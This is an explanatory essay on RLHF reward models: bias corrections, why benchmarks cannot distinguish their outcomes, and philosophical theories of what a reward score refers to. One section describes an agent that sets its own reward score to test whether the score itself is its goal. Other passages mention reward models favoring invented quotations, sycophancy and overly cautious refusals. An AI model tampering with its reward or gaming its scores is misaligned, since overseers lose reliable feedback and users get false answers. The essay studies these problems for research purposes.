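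Results from other models offer some support. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three policies of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. The paper gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

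### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by whether the true quality of the trained policy's answers rises or falls, and whether another spurious feature changes. A simplified model shows how the same correction can lead to different outcomes.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of length, confidence and true quality, and that each of these follows a bell curve in the starting model's answers. The reward model gives a points for each standard deviation of length, and the correction removes this bonus. The average of any other feature then changes by

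−(its correlation with length) × a/β

If a and β are both 0.2, average length falls by one standard deviation. Features correlated with length also shift, even though the correction doesn't change their weights in the score. The table shows the results of the same correction for four starting models.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
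|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success, but with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's shorter answers are worse and more confident than its longer ones. A correction can also leave quality and the other features unchanged, in which case it has no effect that matters for this classification.

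Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case applying half of it would improve quality. In other cases no weaker version helps, for example because the feature carried useful information. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying several strengths to tell these cases apart.

### Why a fixed benchmark can't tell these outcomes apart

All four rows use the same reward model and the same correction. If developers tested them on the same benchmark of answers collected in advance, the results would be identical in every row, whether the benchmark measured accuracy, the link between score and length, or anything else about those answers. Yet quality improves in two rows and falls in the other two.

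Lamparth and colleagues use this idea to prove the first of their two theorems, that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection. Adding answers, checking more features or even knowing the true quality of every answer does not help, because none of these shows how the features occur together in the policy's own writing.

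The theorem applies when the test answers do not come from the starting model, as is usual in reward-model benchmarks. Answers sampled from the starting model would reveal the correlations in the table. Even then, developers would have to work out how far training will push the policy, which depends on the size of the score gaps. A correction that halves every score leaves all the rankings on a benchmark unchanged but has the same effect as doubling β. The researchers therefore also want developers to report the spread of scores before and after a correction.

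The second theorem is more encouraging. Developers can always identify the outcome if they train one policy with the correction and one without, then compare the two on true quality and every other spurious feature. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in those same quantities. The theorem is useful because it specifies what to measure, but nobody has a complete list of spurious features or a perfect measure of quality.

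Despite a mathematical limit on benchmarks, accuracy on them is a fairly good guide to which reward model will work better. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results when the policy picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. However, reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different results.

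### Testing corrections on new answers

Full training runs take a lot of compute, so researchers often use best-of-N instead, a test in which a language model writes N answers to each prompt and the reward model picks one. Lamparth and colleagues used this test, with N at 64, on two published corrections for length. One was the method of removing a direction from the reward model. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), fits a curve of score against length over many answers and subtracts it from the scores.

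The calibration worked by its own standard, reducing the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a set of everyday requests. But a reward model picking the best answer only compares answers to the same prompt, and the results there were different. The first three columns of numbers show the correlation among answers to the same prompt. The last two show how often the answer chosen after calibration beat the one chosen without it, according to a language-model judge that adjusts for length.

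| Reward model | Length correlation, uncorrected | After calibration | After removing a direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
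| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all four newer models favored shorter answers to the same prompt. A likely reason is that some prompts call for long answers and also tend to get high scores. The calibration curve treats this difference between prompts as an effect of length, so it subtracts too much from the scores of longer answers to any one prompt. On maths problems, calibration instead left every model favoring longer solutions. The Ai2 model's accuracy on these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

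Removing a direction did better for four of the five models, but it made the Ai2 model's choices worse on everyday requests. Most differences in win rate are small. The comparison also isn't neutral, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the method that did better, and the researchers used a single untuned setting for the other method.

### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none had enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without creating another. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those it fell only in the best-of-64 test above. Another 12 tested a policy's answers and found better quality, but did not report changes in the other features needed to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's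 quality. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the policy's answers, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment.

A lower length bias on a benchmark is not enough to show that a correction worked. Many of the corrections may still have worked, and the 12 with better quality are probably worth using even if some introduced a minor new bias.

The researchers recommend testing every correction with at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. But their own main experiment used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single language model graded the trivia answers.

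Even a thorough test covers only the features that somebody thought to include. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched for unexpected preferences in the same Skywork V2 Llama model, using rewritten answers of the same length. The reward model favored 10 of 17 candidate features that a stronger language model disfavored. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official, all of which a test of length, confidence and sycophancy would miss. A policy trained on the reward model's scores would not necessarily learn all 10.

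## What does a reward model's score refer to?

When a reward model gives an answer extra points for an invented quotation, those points are an error if the score stands for the quality of the answer. If the score instead stands for how likely raters are to choose the answer, the extra points may be accurate, because an invented quotation can impress raters who don't check it.

Suppose raters compare two answers to the question of what temperature water boils at on the summit of Everest, and nearly all of them believe that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. They choose answer B, which gives that figure, over answer A, which gives the correct figure of about 70 °C, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Its scores correctly predict the raters' choice but favor the wrong answer. Philosophers and linguists have several theories of how one thing comes to stand for another, and these theories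 disagree about what the score refers to in this case.

### Differences between scores

The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure thought that words get their value from their contrasts with other words. *The Differential Meaning of Models* (Stine and Deitrick, 2025) quotes his description of language as "a system of interdependent terms". The French word *mouton* covers both the animal and its meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat. "Sheep" therefore has a narrower value than *mouton*, even when the two words refer to the same animal.

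Scores learned from comparisons are like the values of words, because training fixes only the differences between scores. But "sheep" would change its value if English lost the word "mutton", whereas the gap between the scores of answers A and B stays the same whatever other answers are available.

Saussure also compared words to coins. To know what a five-franc coin is worth, we need to know how it compares with a one-franc coin and how much bread it will buy. Comparisons between answers show how the answers rank against each other, but they don't relate a score to anything outside the ranking. If a score were only a place in a ranking, putting B above A could be inconsistent with other scores but not false.

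*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) distinguishes discrimination, which is judging whether two things differ and by how much, from identification, which is recognizing a thing as a member of a category. Somebody could tell two horses apart without knowing that either was a horse. Likewise, a reward model might score "85 °C" above "100 °C" because it is closer to the correct temperature, but the difference in scores wouldn't show that both answers are wrong.

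### Signs and their objects

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce added the interpreter to the theory of signs. Zangari and Picca (2026) explain in *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* that Saussure's sign has two parts, a signifier and what it signifies, while Peirce's has three: the sign, the object it stands for, and the interpretant, which is the understanding the sign produces. For example, the word "Venus" leads an astronomer to think of a planet and a classicist to think of a goddess.

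In *Making Meaning*, Kearney and Oxton (2019) give the example of smoke from a campfire. The fire is the object, the smoke is the sign, and the interpretant is the conclusion that there are people in the forest. This combination can serve as a sign of something else, so signs form chains. The path from an answer to a policy is such a chain. The text of answer B is a sign of the boiling point, the rater's label is a sign of which answer is better, and the score is a sign that guides the policy's training.

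Peirce also distinguished the immediate object, which is the object as the sign presents it, from the dynamic object, which is the object as it really is. The immediate object of answer B is a summit where water boils at 100 °C. The dynamic object is the real summit, where water boils at about 70 °C. This mismatch is what is wrong with the answer, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with the score, because the score's object might be the raters' preference, which the score presents accurately.

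Peirce's best-known classification sorts signs by how they connect with their objects. An icon resembles its object, as a map does. An index has a real connection with its object, as smoke does with fire. A symbol depends on a convention, as most words do. A rater's label is a symbol because the rating instructions make a click on B mean "B is better". It is also an index of whatever made the rater click, which can include tiredness.

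A confident tone is an index of knowledge only when writers sound sure because they know. When Hosking and colleagues told a language model to write assertively, its tone came from the instruction rather than from knowledge, but crowdworkers still noticed fewer errors in the assertive answers.

The score most directly reflects the text and the raters' past choices. It is connected to the air pressure on Everest only through people who measured that pressure, wrote about it or learned about it.

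Kearney and Oxton argue that a machine's learned predictions, such as how long it will take to bump into a wall, lack something Peirce required for meaning. A person who sees smoke can apply a general concept, such as "campfire" rather than "forest fire", whereas a prediction blends all past experience into one number. A reward model's score has the same limitation, since a score of 3.1 could come from accuracy, polish or both. A generative reward model writes out a comparison before scoring, so it does use general concepts such as accuracy, but its written reasons may not be what determined the score.

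### Can a score be false?

In *Meaning*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957) separated two senses of the word "mean". The first, natural meaning, is the sense in "Those spots mean measles". If the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. The second is non-natural meaning, as when three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. The rings would still mean that if the conductor rang them by mistake when half the seats were empty. Somebody who means something in this second sense intends to affect an audience partly by getting the audience to recognize that intention.

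A paid rater's click usually has non-natural meaning. The rater clicks on B to tell the developer that B is better, and the click means this even when B is worse. If a tired rater clicks on B at random, the click still means that B is better, just as a lie means what the liar's words mean, but it is also a natural sign that the rater is tired. A ChatGPT user who presses the thumbs-up button may only want to say thank you, so developers who treat every thumbs-up as a judgment of quality could misunderstand users.

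A learner could treat labels as natural signs and look for whatever predicts the rater's click. It could instead treat them as messages and try to infer what the rater wanted to convey, allowing for the rater's mistakes. *Can Few Shot Learning Teach AI Right from Wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the second ability "to do reference" and argues that it requires reasoning about human intentions and categories. Ordinary reward-model training treats labels as natural signs. It reduces the error in predicting clicks, and nothing in the formula represents what the rater was trying to convey.

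The only intentions behind the score are those of the people who build and use the reward model. A high score also can't naturally mean that an answer is correct, because some wrong answers get high scores. If a high score means that an answer is good, that meaning must come from people, as the meaning of a fuel gauge does.

### Which cause does the score represent?

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain meaning without starting from anyone's intentions. In his early work, a signal carries the information that something is true only if, given the signal and the background conditions, it is certain to be true. A working fuel gauge meets this standard, but a score gap of 1.1 doesn't, because it gives only a 75% chance that a rater will choose the higher-scoring answer. We could relax the standard and let a signal represent whatever it most reliably varies with, but this creates two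 problems.

Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, called one of them the disjunction problem. Suppose somebody sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If the thought stands for anything that reliably causes it, it stands for "horse, or cow on a dark night". Then the thought would be true, and nobody could ever mistake a cow for a horse. Similarly, if a reward model reliably gives high scores to both correct answers and confident wrong ones, then on this view a high score stands for "correct, or wrong but confident", and B deserves its high score. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that a representation must be able to get things wrong, and that correlations alone don't allow for this.

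The other is the problem of distance. A horse reflects light, which forms an image on the eye, and the image leads to the thought "horse". The thought varies with the horse, the light and the image, often most closely with the image, yet it is about the horse.

A label also has a chain of causes. Imagine 100 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Raters choose the right answer in 74 pairs. In 15, a common misconception leads them to choose the wrong one. In 8, they know which answer is right but judge the other better overall because it sounds confident. In the last 3, they press the wrong button.

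| What the label might stand for | Labels it matches |
|---|---|
| The answer that is right | 74 |
| The answer raters believe is right | 89 |
| The answer raters judge to be better | 97 |
| The answer whose button they press | 100 |

The closer a possible referent of the score is to the label itself, the better it fits the data. This is the subject of *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose AI safety articles were mostly written by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In its example, one person places objects in front of an AI's camera and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry on a pedestal. She will also press it for a plastic strawberry that fools her. If she slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf, the most accurate theory of when the button is pressed has to include banana peels. The article concludes that,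 for a sufficiently capable AI, the concept that best fits the labels will always be "whatever makes the positive-instance button be pressed".

An ordinary reward model has a milder version of this problem. It receives only the question and the answer, so it cannot predict slips of the finger, and at best it could match the raters' judgments on the 100 pairs. If all 26 wrong labels were random slips, no rule based on the text could be expected to predict labels better than correctness does. But misconceptions and confident tone leave traces in the text that a reward model can learn.

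Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem was to ask which connection depends on which. Cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do. If horses stopped causing them, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause them if cows stopped. Raters' preference for confident answers may depend on their interest in correctness in the same way, if they like confidence because it usually goes with knowledge. When they chose a confident wrong answer, they would then be mistaking it for a correct one.

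The same test can give a different result for a reward model. The old DeBERTa model favored longer maths solutions but could not tell right solutions from wrong ones of about the same length. Because it didn't respond to correctness, its preference for length can't have depended on such a response. On Fodor's theory, then, a high score for a long wrong solution would not be a mistaken sign of correctness. The newer models do respond to correctness, and it is unclear whether their preference for unhedged answers depends on that response.

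### What is the score for?

Dretske later added the idea of function and illustrated it with bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these magnets point the bacteria towards magnetic north and downwards, away from oxygen-rich surface water that would kill them. Bacteria moved to the southern hemisphere swim up into that water and die. If the magnets' function is to represent the direction of safe water, the magnets misrepresent it there, but if their function is to represent magnetic north, they are still correct.

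The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who based her theory on function, favored safe water as the answer. Swimming north helped the bacteria's ancestors survive only because it took them to water with little oxygen. Fodor objected to such theories on the grounds that evolution can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together. Millikan replied that only one of them explains why the mechanism was beneficial.

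A reward model in the Everest case resembles the bacteria in the southern hemisphere. It correctly predicts what raters choose, but it leads to the wrong answer. However, the bacteria's magnets developed where north led to safety, whereas the reward model's training included pairs in which the chosen answer wasn't the correct one, and training favored the chosen answer each time. In the 100 imaginary pairs, correctness explains why training strengthened the winning answer in at most 74 cases, while the raters' choice explains all 100. If training history determines the score's function, the score stands for what raters choose.

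Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a state can have a function it often fails to perform. Prey animals react to many predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. So a score could stand for correctness even if it were often wrong. But evolution tolerates false alarms despite their harm, whereas a high score for B counts as a success in training.

Developers also select among reward models after training, often using benchmarks with checked answers. If they kept a reward model because it scored right answers above wrong ones, correctness helps to explain why it is in use. OpenAI similarly selected against a policy when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. On Millikan's theory, what a signal refers to also depends on who or what uses it. The procedure that trains the policy works equally well whether the high score goes to 70 °C or 100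 °C, but people who ask the chatbot about the boiling point of water on Everest benefit only if it goes to 70 °C.

The developers' purpose alone doesn't settle what a reward model's score refers to. Stine and Deitrick argue that what a sign stands for depends on someone's ends, and that a machine's ends come from outside it. On this view, if the developers wanted true and useful answers, the reward model's score for B is wrong. But the same developers may also want answers that make users come back, and the theory gives no way to decide which purpose counts. Purpose also isn't enough to connect a device with the world. People use dowsing rods to find water, but a rod's movement carries no information about where the water is.

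The table compares what the different approaches imply when raters systematically make the Everest mistake.

| What determines the reference | What the score stands for | Is B's higher score an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with other scores | A place in the ranking | No |
| The most reliable correlation | What raters tend to choose | No |
| The history of training on labels | What raters tend to choose | No |
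| Selection on benchmarks with checked answers | Correctness, at least on the topics tested | Yes, if altitude is among them |
| The message raters intended | The better answer under their instructions | Yes |
| The developers' purpose | True and useful answers | Yes, if that was the purpose |

People's reactions to new information support the approaches in the bottom half of the table. In the shopping study, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback rated it much lower once they knew what they had bought. If the first rating had only reported their impression, they would have had no reason to take it back. However, they may have thought the second rating asked how satisfied they were now. The evidence would be clearer if a rater looked up the boiling point and asked to correct the original label.

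### Does human feedback connect words with the world?

A reward model starts as a language model, so we can also ask whether its internal representations of Everest are about Everest at all. In Harnad's version of this problem, someone tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese characters, and the learner never finds out what any of them stand for, even though Chinese readers know.

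Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the words of modern language models can refer to things in the world even if the models have no cameras or bodies. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it because they learned of it from others. Language models also learn of it from what people have said, and pass that on to their users.

This provides the connection with the world but not the possibility of error. A language model's immediate task is to predict the next word, and the only standard for success is the word that came next in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that RLHF can supply a standard outside language. Developers tell raters to reward truthful answers, so the policy's training depends partly on whether its answers match reality. The policy thereby acquires the function of producing true statements, and it fails at that function when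 it states something false. They doubt that CLIP, which learned only to match images with captions, refers to things in the world, because its training has no such standard.

The Everest case challenges this argument. The policy learns from a reward model, which learned from raters who believed that water boils at 100 °C on Everest, so on this question training rewarded the false answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the function comes from the training as a whole, in which true answers mostly did better. This reply works only if we assign functions to the whole training process rather than topic by topic, and the theory doesn't determine which we should do.

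*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarizes a later version of the argument, which requires a selection history that gives an internal state the function of carrying information about the world. This requirement is harder for the reward model's score to meet, because selection for predicting labels could give the score the function of carrying information about raters but not about correctness. The model's internal representation of Everest could still be about the mountain.

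*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a language model's words refer to things if this isn't evidence that the model understands them. For reward models, one gain would be a way to say when a score is wrong. If a score refers to correctness, a high score for a false answer is wrong even when every rater agrees with the score.

### When an agent reads the reward

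The problem of distance can also arise one step later, when a policy learns from the score. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyzes an idealized agent that learns about its goal from observations. People send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied with the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

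Suppose an agent answers questions about mountains and has found a way to set its own score. One hypothesis is that high scores go to correct answers, and another is that the score itself is the goal. Both fit everything the agent has seen. To test them, it gives a wrong answer and sets the score to the maximum. The high score contradicts the first hypothesis and fits the second. Arbital's article describes the same problem, in which the experiment interferes with the channel that was supposed to carry information about what people wanted.

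Cohen and colleagues state that their argument depends on a few assumptions, and an ordinary chatbot trained with RLHF doesn't obviously satisfy them. It can write text but usually can't tamper with its score, and training adjusts its parameters without requiring it to treat each score as evidence about a goal. The nearest equivalent to tampering is writing answers that score well for reasons other than quality. The argument is more relevant to agents that work on computers and could reach the system that calculates their reward.

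In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx proposed interpreting reward signals as information about value rather than as value itself. An agent that interpreted its rewards this way would have less reason to tamper with them, because falsifying a report of value doesn't create any. It would still have to work out from the reports what people value, and the raters' misconception about boiling points would mislead it.

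### Perhaps the score doesn't refer to anything

One response to this disagreement is that there is no further fact about what a score refers to. On this view, once we know the score a reward model gives each possible answer, we know everything that matters for training.

Suppose two companies build reward models whose scores match on every answer, though one company wanted true answers and the other wanted popular ones. If purpose determines reference, the two models' scores refer to different things. But the same training procedure would produce the same policy with either model, so the difference in reference would not affect the chatbot.

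De Font Reaulx gives a related example of a man, Kurt, who organizes his life around holiness. We can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing is holy. Similarly, we might explain a policy's behavior by the score each answer gets, without finding anything the scores refer to.

Stuart Armstrong (2020) defends a more moderate position in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*. He imagines an encyclopedia in Linear A, an ancient script that nobody can read. The encyclopedia is almost useless until somebody finds a short text with a translation, and then it becomes informative about the world. Armstrong concludes that we should ask what symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts. We would usually trust a person inside a room over a person outside it to count the people there, but perhaps not if the light is poor and one of the "people" is a convincing robot. Likewise,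 a reward model's scores could be a good guide to correctness in arithmetic but a bad one on boiling points at high altitude.

Another of Armstrong's examples shows which part of the question would remain. Someone who has seen only white rabbits calls them "gavagai". The word might mean "white rabbit", or it might mean "rabbit" while the speaker also believes all rabbits are white. Both interpretations fit everything the speaker has said so far, but they may differ on whether the word applies to a brown rabbit.

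A reward model that favors 100 °C may follow what people believe, or it may follow the truth but have learned one error about boiling points. Suppose many raters believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice, but the training data contained nothing about lightning. A reward model that follows people's beliefs would favor an answer that repeats the myth, while one that follows the truth apart from the boiling point error would favor an answer that corrects it. This difference matters even to someone who rejects all talk of reference, because it affects what a policy will learn to say about lightning.

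The deflationary response is also less convincing for labels than for scores. Raters have intentions, and a rater who chose B when following an instruction to choose the more accurate answer meant that B was more accurate. That was false, however well the reward model predicted the choice. Developers also can't decide whether to reproduce or correct the raters' mistake just by knowing how the score generalizes. If they want the chatbot to give the right boiling point, they have to correct the labels for the Everest question, even though the reward model fits them perfectly.

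## How could theories of reference improve rating instructions and tests?

If raters wrongly believe that water boils at 100 °C on Everest, a reward model can learn to give high scores to answers that repeat the mistake. Its developers can call those scores wrong only after deciding whether ratings should measure the raters' opinions or how well an answer serves its reader. They can decide this before rating begins, write it into the instructions, and then test whether the scores measure what they chose.

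### What the question is about

The question "Which answer is better?" leaves raters to decide what "better" means, and longer instructions may do so too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human ratings from NVIDIA, includes the guidelines its raters received. Raters were told to choose "much better" if one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or if the answers differ greatly in readability and formatting. In the Everest example, the rule about mistakes favors the one-line answer A, while the rule about formatting could favor the longer answer B. The label doesn't record which rule the rater applied.

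Raters can also understand the same word differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

*The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (2025) applies Peirce's distinction between immediate and dynamic objects to the prompts people write for chatbots. The immediate object is the user's intention as the wording captures it, and the dynamic object is the reality the user hopes to reach. The distinction also applies to rating instructions. A developer may want readers to learn the right temperature, but an instruction to choose the "better" answer captures very little of that.

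| Question for the rater | What the label reports |
|---|---|
| "Which answer is better?" | Whatever the rater takes "better" to mean |
| "Which answer would you prefer to receive?" | The rater's own preference |
| "Which answer gives the right temperature?" | The accuracy of the text |
| "Which answer leaves the reader with the right temperature?" | What the reader believes afterwards |

An answer can include the right temperature and still leave a hurried reader with the wrong one. If it opens with 100 °C at sea level and doesn't give 70 °C for the summit until three paragraphs later, the reader may remember 100 °C.

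The instruction also has to specify who the reader is and how long after reading they should know the answer. One line may be enough for a mountaineer, but a pupil who has learned that water boils at 100 °C may need an explanation before believing a different figure. A month later, a reader who only read the number may have forgotten it, while one who understood the effect of air pressure might still work out a rough figure. A fuller question would be "After which answer is a reader with no physics background more likely to know the right temperature a week later?"

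Changing the question may not change the ratings very much. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. People compared two short paths of a vehicle that gained and lost points. The researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer?" Asking a second group which path had "better immediate outcomes" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards the path that had collected more points. Asking a third group which path reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, but each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

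Teaching people to calculate the intended quantity, with practice and feedback, worked better. But when they then rated paths in an unfamiliar game, the training carried over only for the simple points total. Those who had learned the more complicated measure of good decisions reported more trouble concentrating. Detailed instructions can therefore be too demanding for raters, although the experiment doesn't show how much detail is too much for rating written answers.

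### Why should the rater's judgment count?

The right question to ask raters also depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's own standards to new cases, in which case a suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?" They may provide evidence about facts, including what most people find offensive. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide what the system should do, in which case they could be asked whether it should be able to produce the answer at all.

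Judging the boiling point requires evidence, so the developer needs people who know it or can look it up. Polling many people who don't know it could make the result less accurate. Coyne notes that majority voting on facts has some mathematical support. If raters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger majority vote is more reliable. But if a common misconception makes each rater more likely to be wrong, a larger vote is less reliable. For example, if each rater has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer, a majority of three will be right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time.

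### Labels that depend on the outcome

A precise question can't give raters knowledge they lack. People who believe that water boils at 100 °C everywhere will still choose B when asked which answer leaves the reader with the right temperature. The developer could instead show A and B to different readers, ask each reader for the boiling point, and label the answer whose readers are more accurate as the better one.

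In Peirce's terms, a click on B is mainly a symbol, because it reports an opinion by a convention. A reader's answer to the test question is an index of what they learned from the text, because reading the text helped cause the answer. The advantage of an index label is that B can't get it just by seeming informative. Ratings given in hindsight, as in the shopping study, fall in between, because they are opinions that the outcome has influenced.

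Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a chatbot with a reward of this kind. The chatbot writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to estimate the probability of each possible answer to a related question, and the correct answer determines the reward:

reward = log(probability the reader gives to the correct answer)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the chatbot's best guess is right 70% of the time. If its paragraphs leave the reader 70% sure of that guess, the average reward is −0.61. The average falls to −0.93 if they leave the reader 95% sure, and to −0.69 if they leave the reader undecided. The chatbot therefore gains from sounding confident only as far as its accuracy justifies. Ordinary reward models often penalize hedges even on answers they have ranked wrongly.

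After this training, the confidence that readers took from the chatbot's text matched its accuracy much better than with chatbots trained for factual accuracy alone, and it was about as accurate as those chatbots. But Band and colleagues didn't measure the results of real decisions, such as a doctor's choice of treatment, because such data are hard to obtain. They used questions from existing datasets instead. They also used a simulated reader in place of a human one during training, so the quality of the labels depended on how well the simulation matched real readers.

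Testing answers on real readers is expensive because what they know afterwards depends on more than the text. Some already know the boiling point, and others don't pay attention. If 80% of A's readers and 60% of B's gave the right temperature, a study would need about 80 readers for each answer to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 90% and 10%, a handful would be enough. Outcome labels also cover only what somebody measures. Adding dangerous advice about oxygen to an answer wouldn't lower its score on a quiz about temperature.

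Opinions are much cheaper to collect, but they aren't perfectly stable either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive, then repeated the task three days later. They chose the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test models.

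### Working back from what raters believed

Many outcomes are too slow or expensive to measure, so developers will still rely on raters' opinions. They could interpret those opinions better if they knew what the raters had believed. Lang and Forré work out when this is possible in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025).

One of their examples is a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and gave positive feedback. That feedback trained the wrong behavior, but it was still good evidence that they valued grasping. The proposed method has four steps:

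1. Describe each behavior by the features people care about. Record how strongly each feature is present and how strongly the rater believes it is present.
2. Assume that the rater's feedback is a sum over the believed features, each multiplied by the value the rater places on it.
3. Find the values that explain the feedback.
4. Use those values to score each behavior by the features it really has.

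In the Everest example, suppose a rater cares about two features, correctness and polish, and believes that 100 °C is right. A third answer, C, is as polished as B but says 150 °C, which the rater knows is wrong. A 1 means the feature is present.

| Answer | True correctness, polish | Believed correctness, polish | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 70 °C, plain | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B: 100 °C, polished | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
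| C: 150 °C, polished | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |

If we had only A and B and used their true features, we would conclude that correctness is worth nothing to this rater and polish is worth 3. If we instead used the features the rater believed they had, we would learn that the two values add up to 3 but not how much each is worth, so we couldn't tell which answer should score higher. The rating of C shows that polish is worth 1, so correctness must be worth 2. By the rater's own values, A should therefore score 2 and B only 1, although the rater preferred B.

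Lang and Forré prove that the correct scores are no longer ambiguous if the true features of every possible behavior can be built by adding and subtracting sets of features that raters believed they saw. In the example, subtracting the believed features of C from those of B gives (1, 0), the true features of A. The believed features of C equal the true features of B.

Ambiguity remains when raters never notice a feature that matters. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a person judges computer programs and misses a security flaw in one of them. If the person notices no security flaws in the other programs either, the feedback is consistent with any value for security flaws, even a positive one. Adding one program with a security flaw that the person notices can fix this. The missed flaw then gets the right score too, as long as the developer knows that the person missed it.

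The method's weak point is that it depends on knowing what people believe. If the rater knew that 100 °C was wrong and chose B for its polish, the calculation would wrongly attribute the choice to a concern for correctness. The basic theory also assumes that raters give exact numbers and that the values of features simply add up.

Lang and Forré suggest approximating raters' beliefs with a language model. The internal representations of a capable model would stand in for the true features. Developers could get the believed features from the same model, told to think like a typical human evaluator, or from an earlier, less capable version. They would fit the values to people's ratings using the believed features, then score answers using the true ones.

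The paper doesn't test this proposal, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that a model can imitate a person's mistake in its output while still representing the truth internally. In the Everest example, the model would have to represent 100 °C as correct, not just write it. A simpler, partial solution is to ask raters what they think the boiling point is before they compare the answers.

### Four checks on one reward model

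Knowing what raters believed also helps a developer find out, after training, which link in the chain from outcome to policy has failed. The table shows invented results for one reward model. The first three checks use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the score gap for a pair into a predicted vote, then compare that prediction with the votes of many raters on the same pair.

| Check | Pair | Score gap | Predicted vote | Actual vote |
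|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to wording | Answer A in formal English, against the original | 1.2 for formal English | 77% | 55% |
| Sensitivity to substance | Answer A changed to 100 °C, against the original | 0.3 for 100 °C | 57% | 57% |
| Dependence on the prompt | The same pair, but the question is about sea level | 0.3 for 100 °C | 57% | 95% |

**Invariance to wording.** Raters slightly preferred the formal version, and the reward model favored it more strongly than they did. The problem arose in how the model learned to score from their labels. If 77% of raters had chosen the formal version, the model would have matched their preference accurately, and the developer would need to examine how tone affected their judgment.

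**Sensitivity to substance.** The model favors the wrong temperature by the same margin as the raters do, so the developer should ask the raters for the boiling point. If they say 100 °C, they have a false belief about it. If they say 70 °C but still chose the other answer, their judgment didn't match their belief. If they choose differently when they see the pair again, the label may not be a reliable record of any judgment.

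**Dependence on the prompt.** At sea level, 100 °C is right, and nearly all the raters know it. The model's gap is the same as it was for Everest, so the model seems to ignore altitude. This is another failure in the step from label to score. The model's agreement with the raters about Everest may also have been luck, because a small preference for "100 °C" in every context would have produced the same gap.

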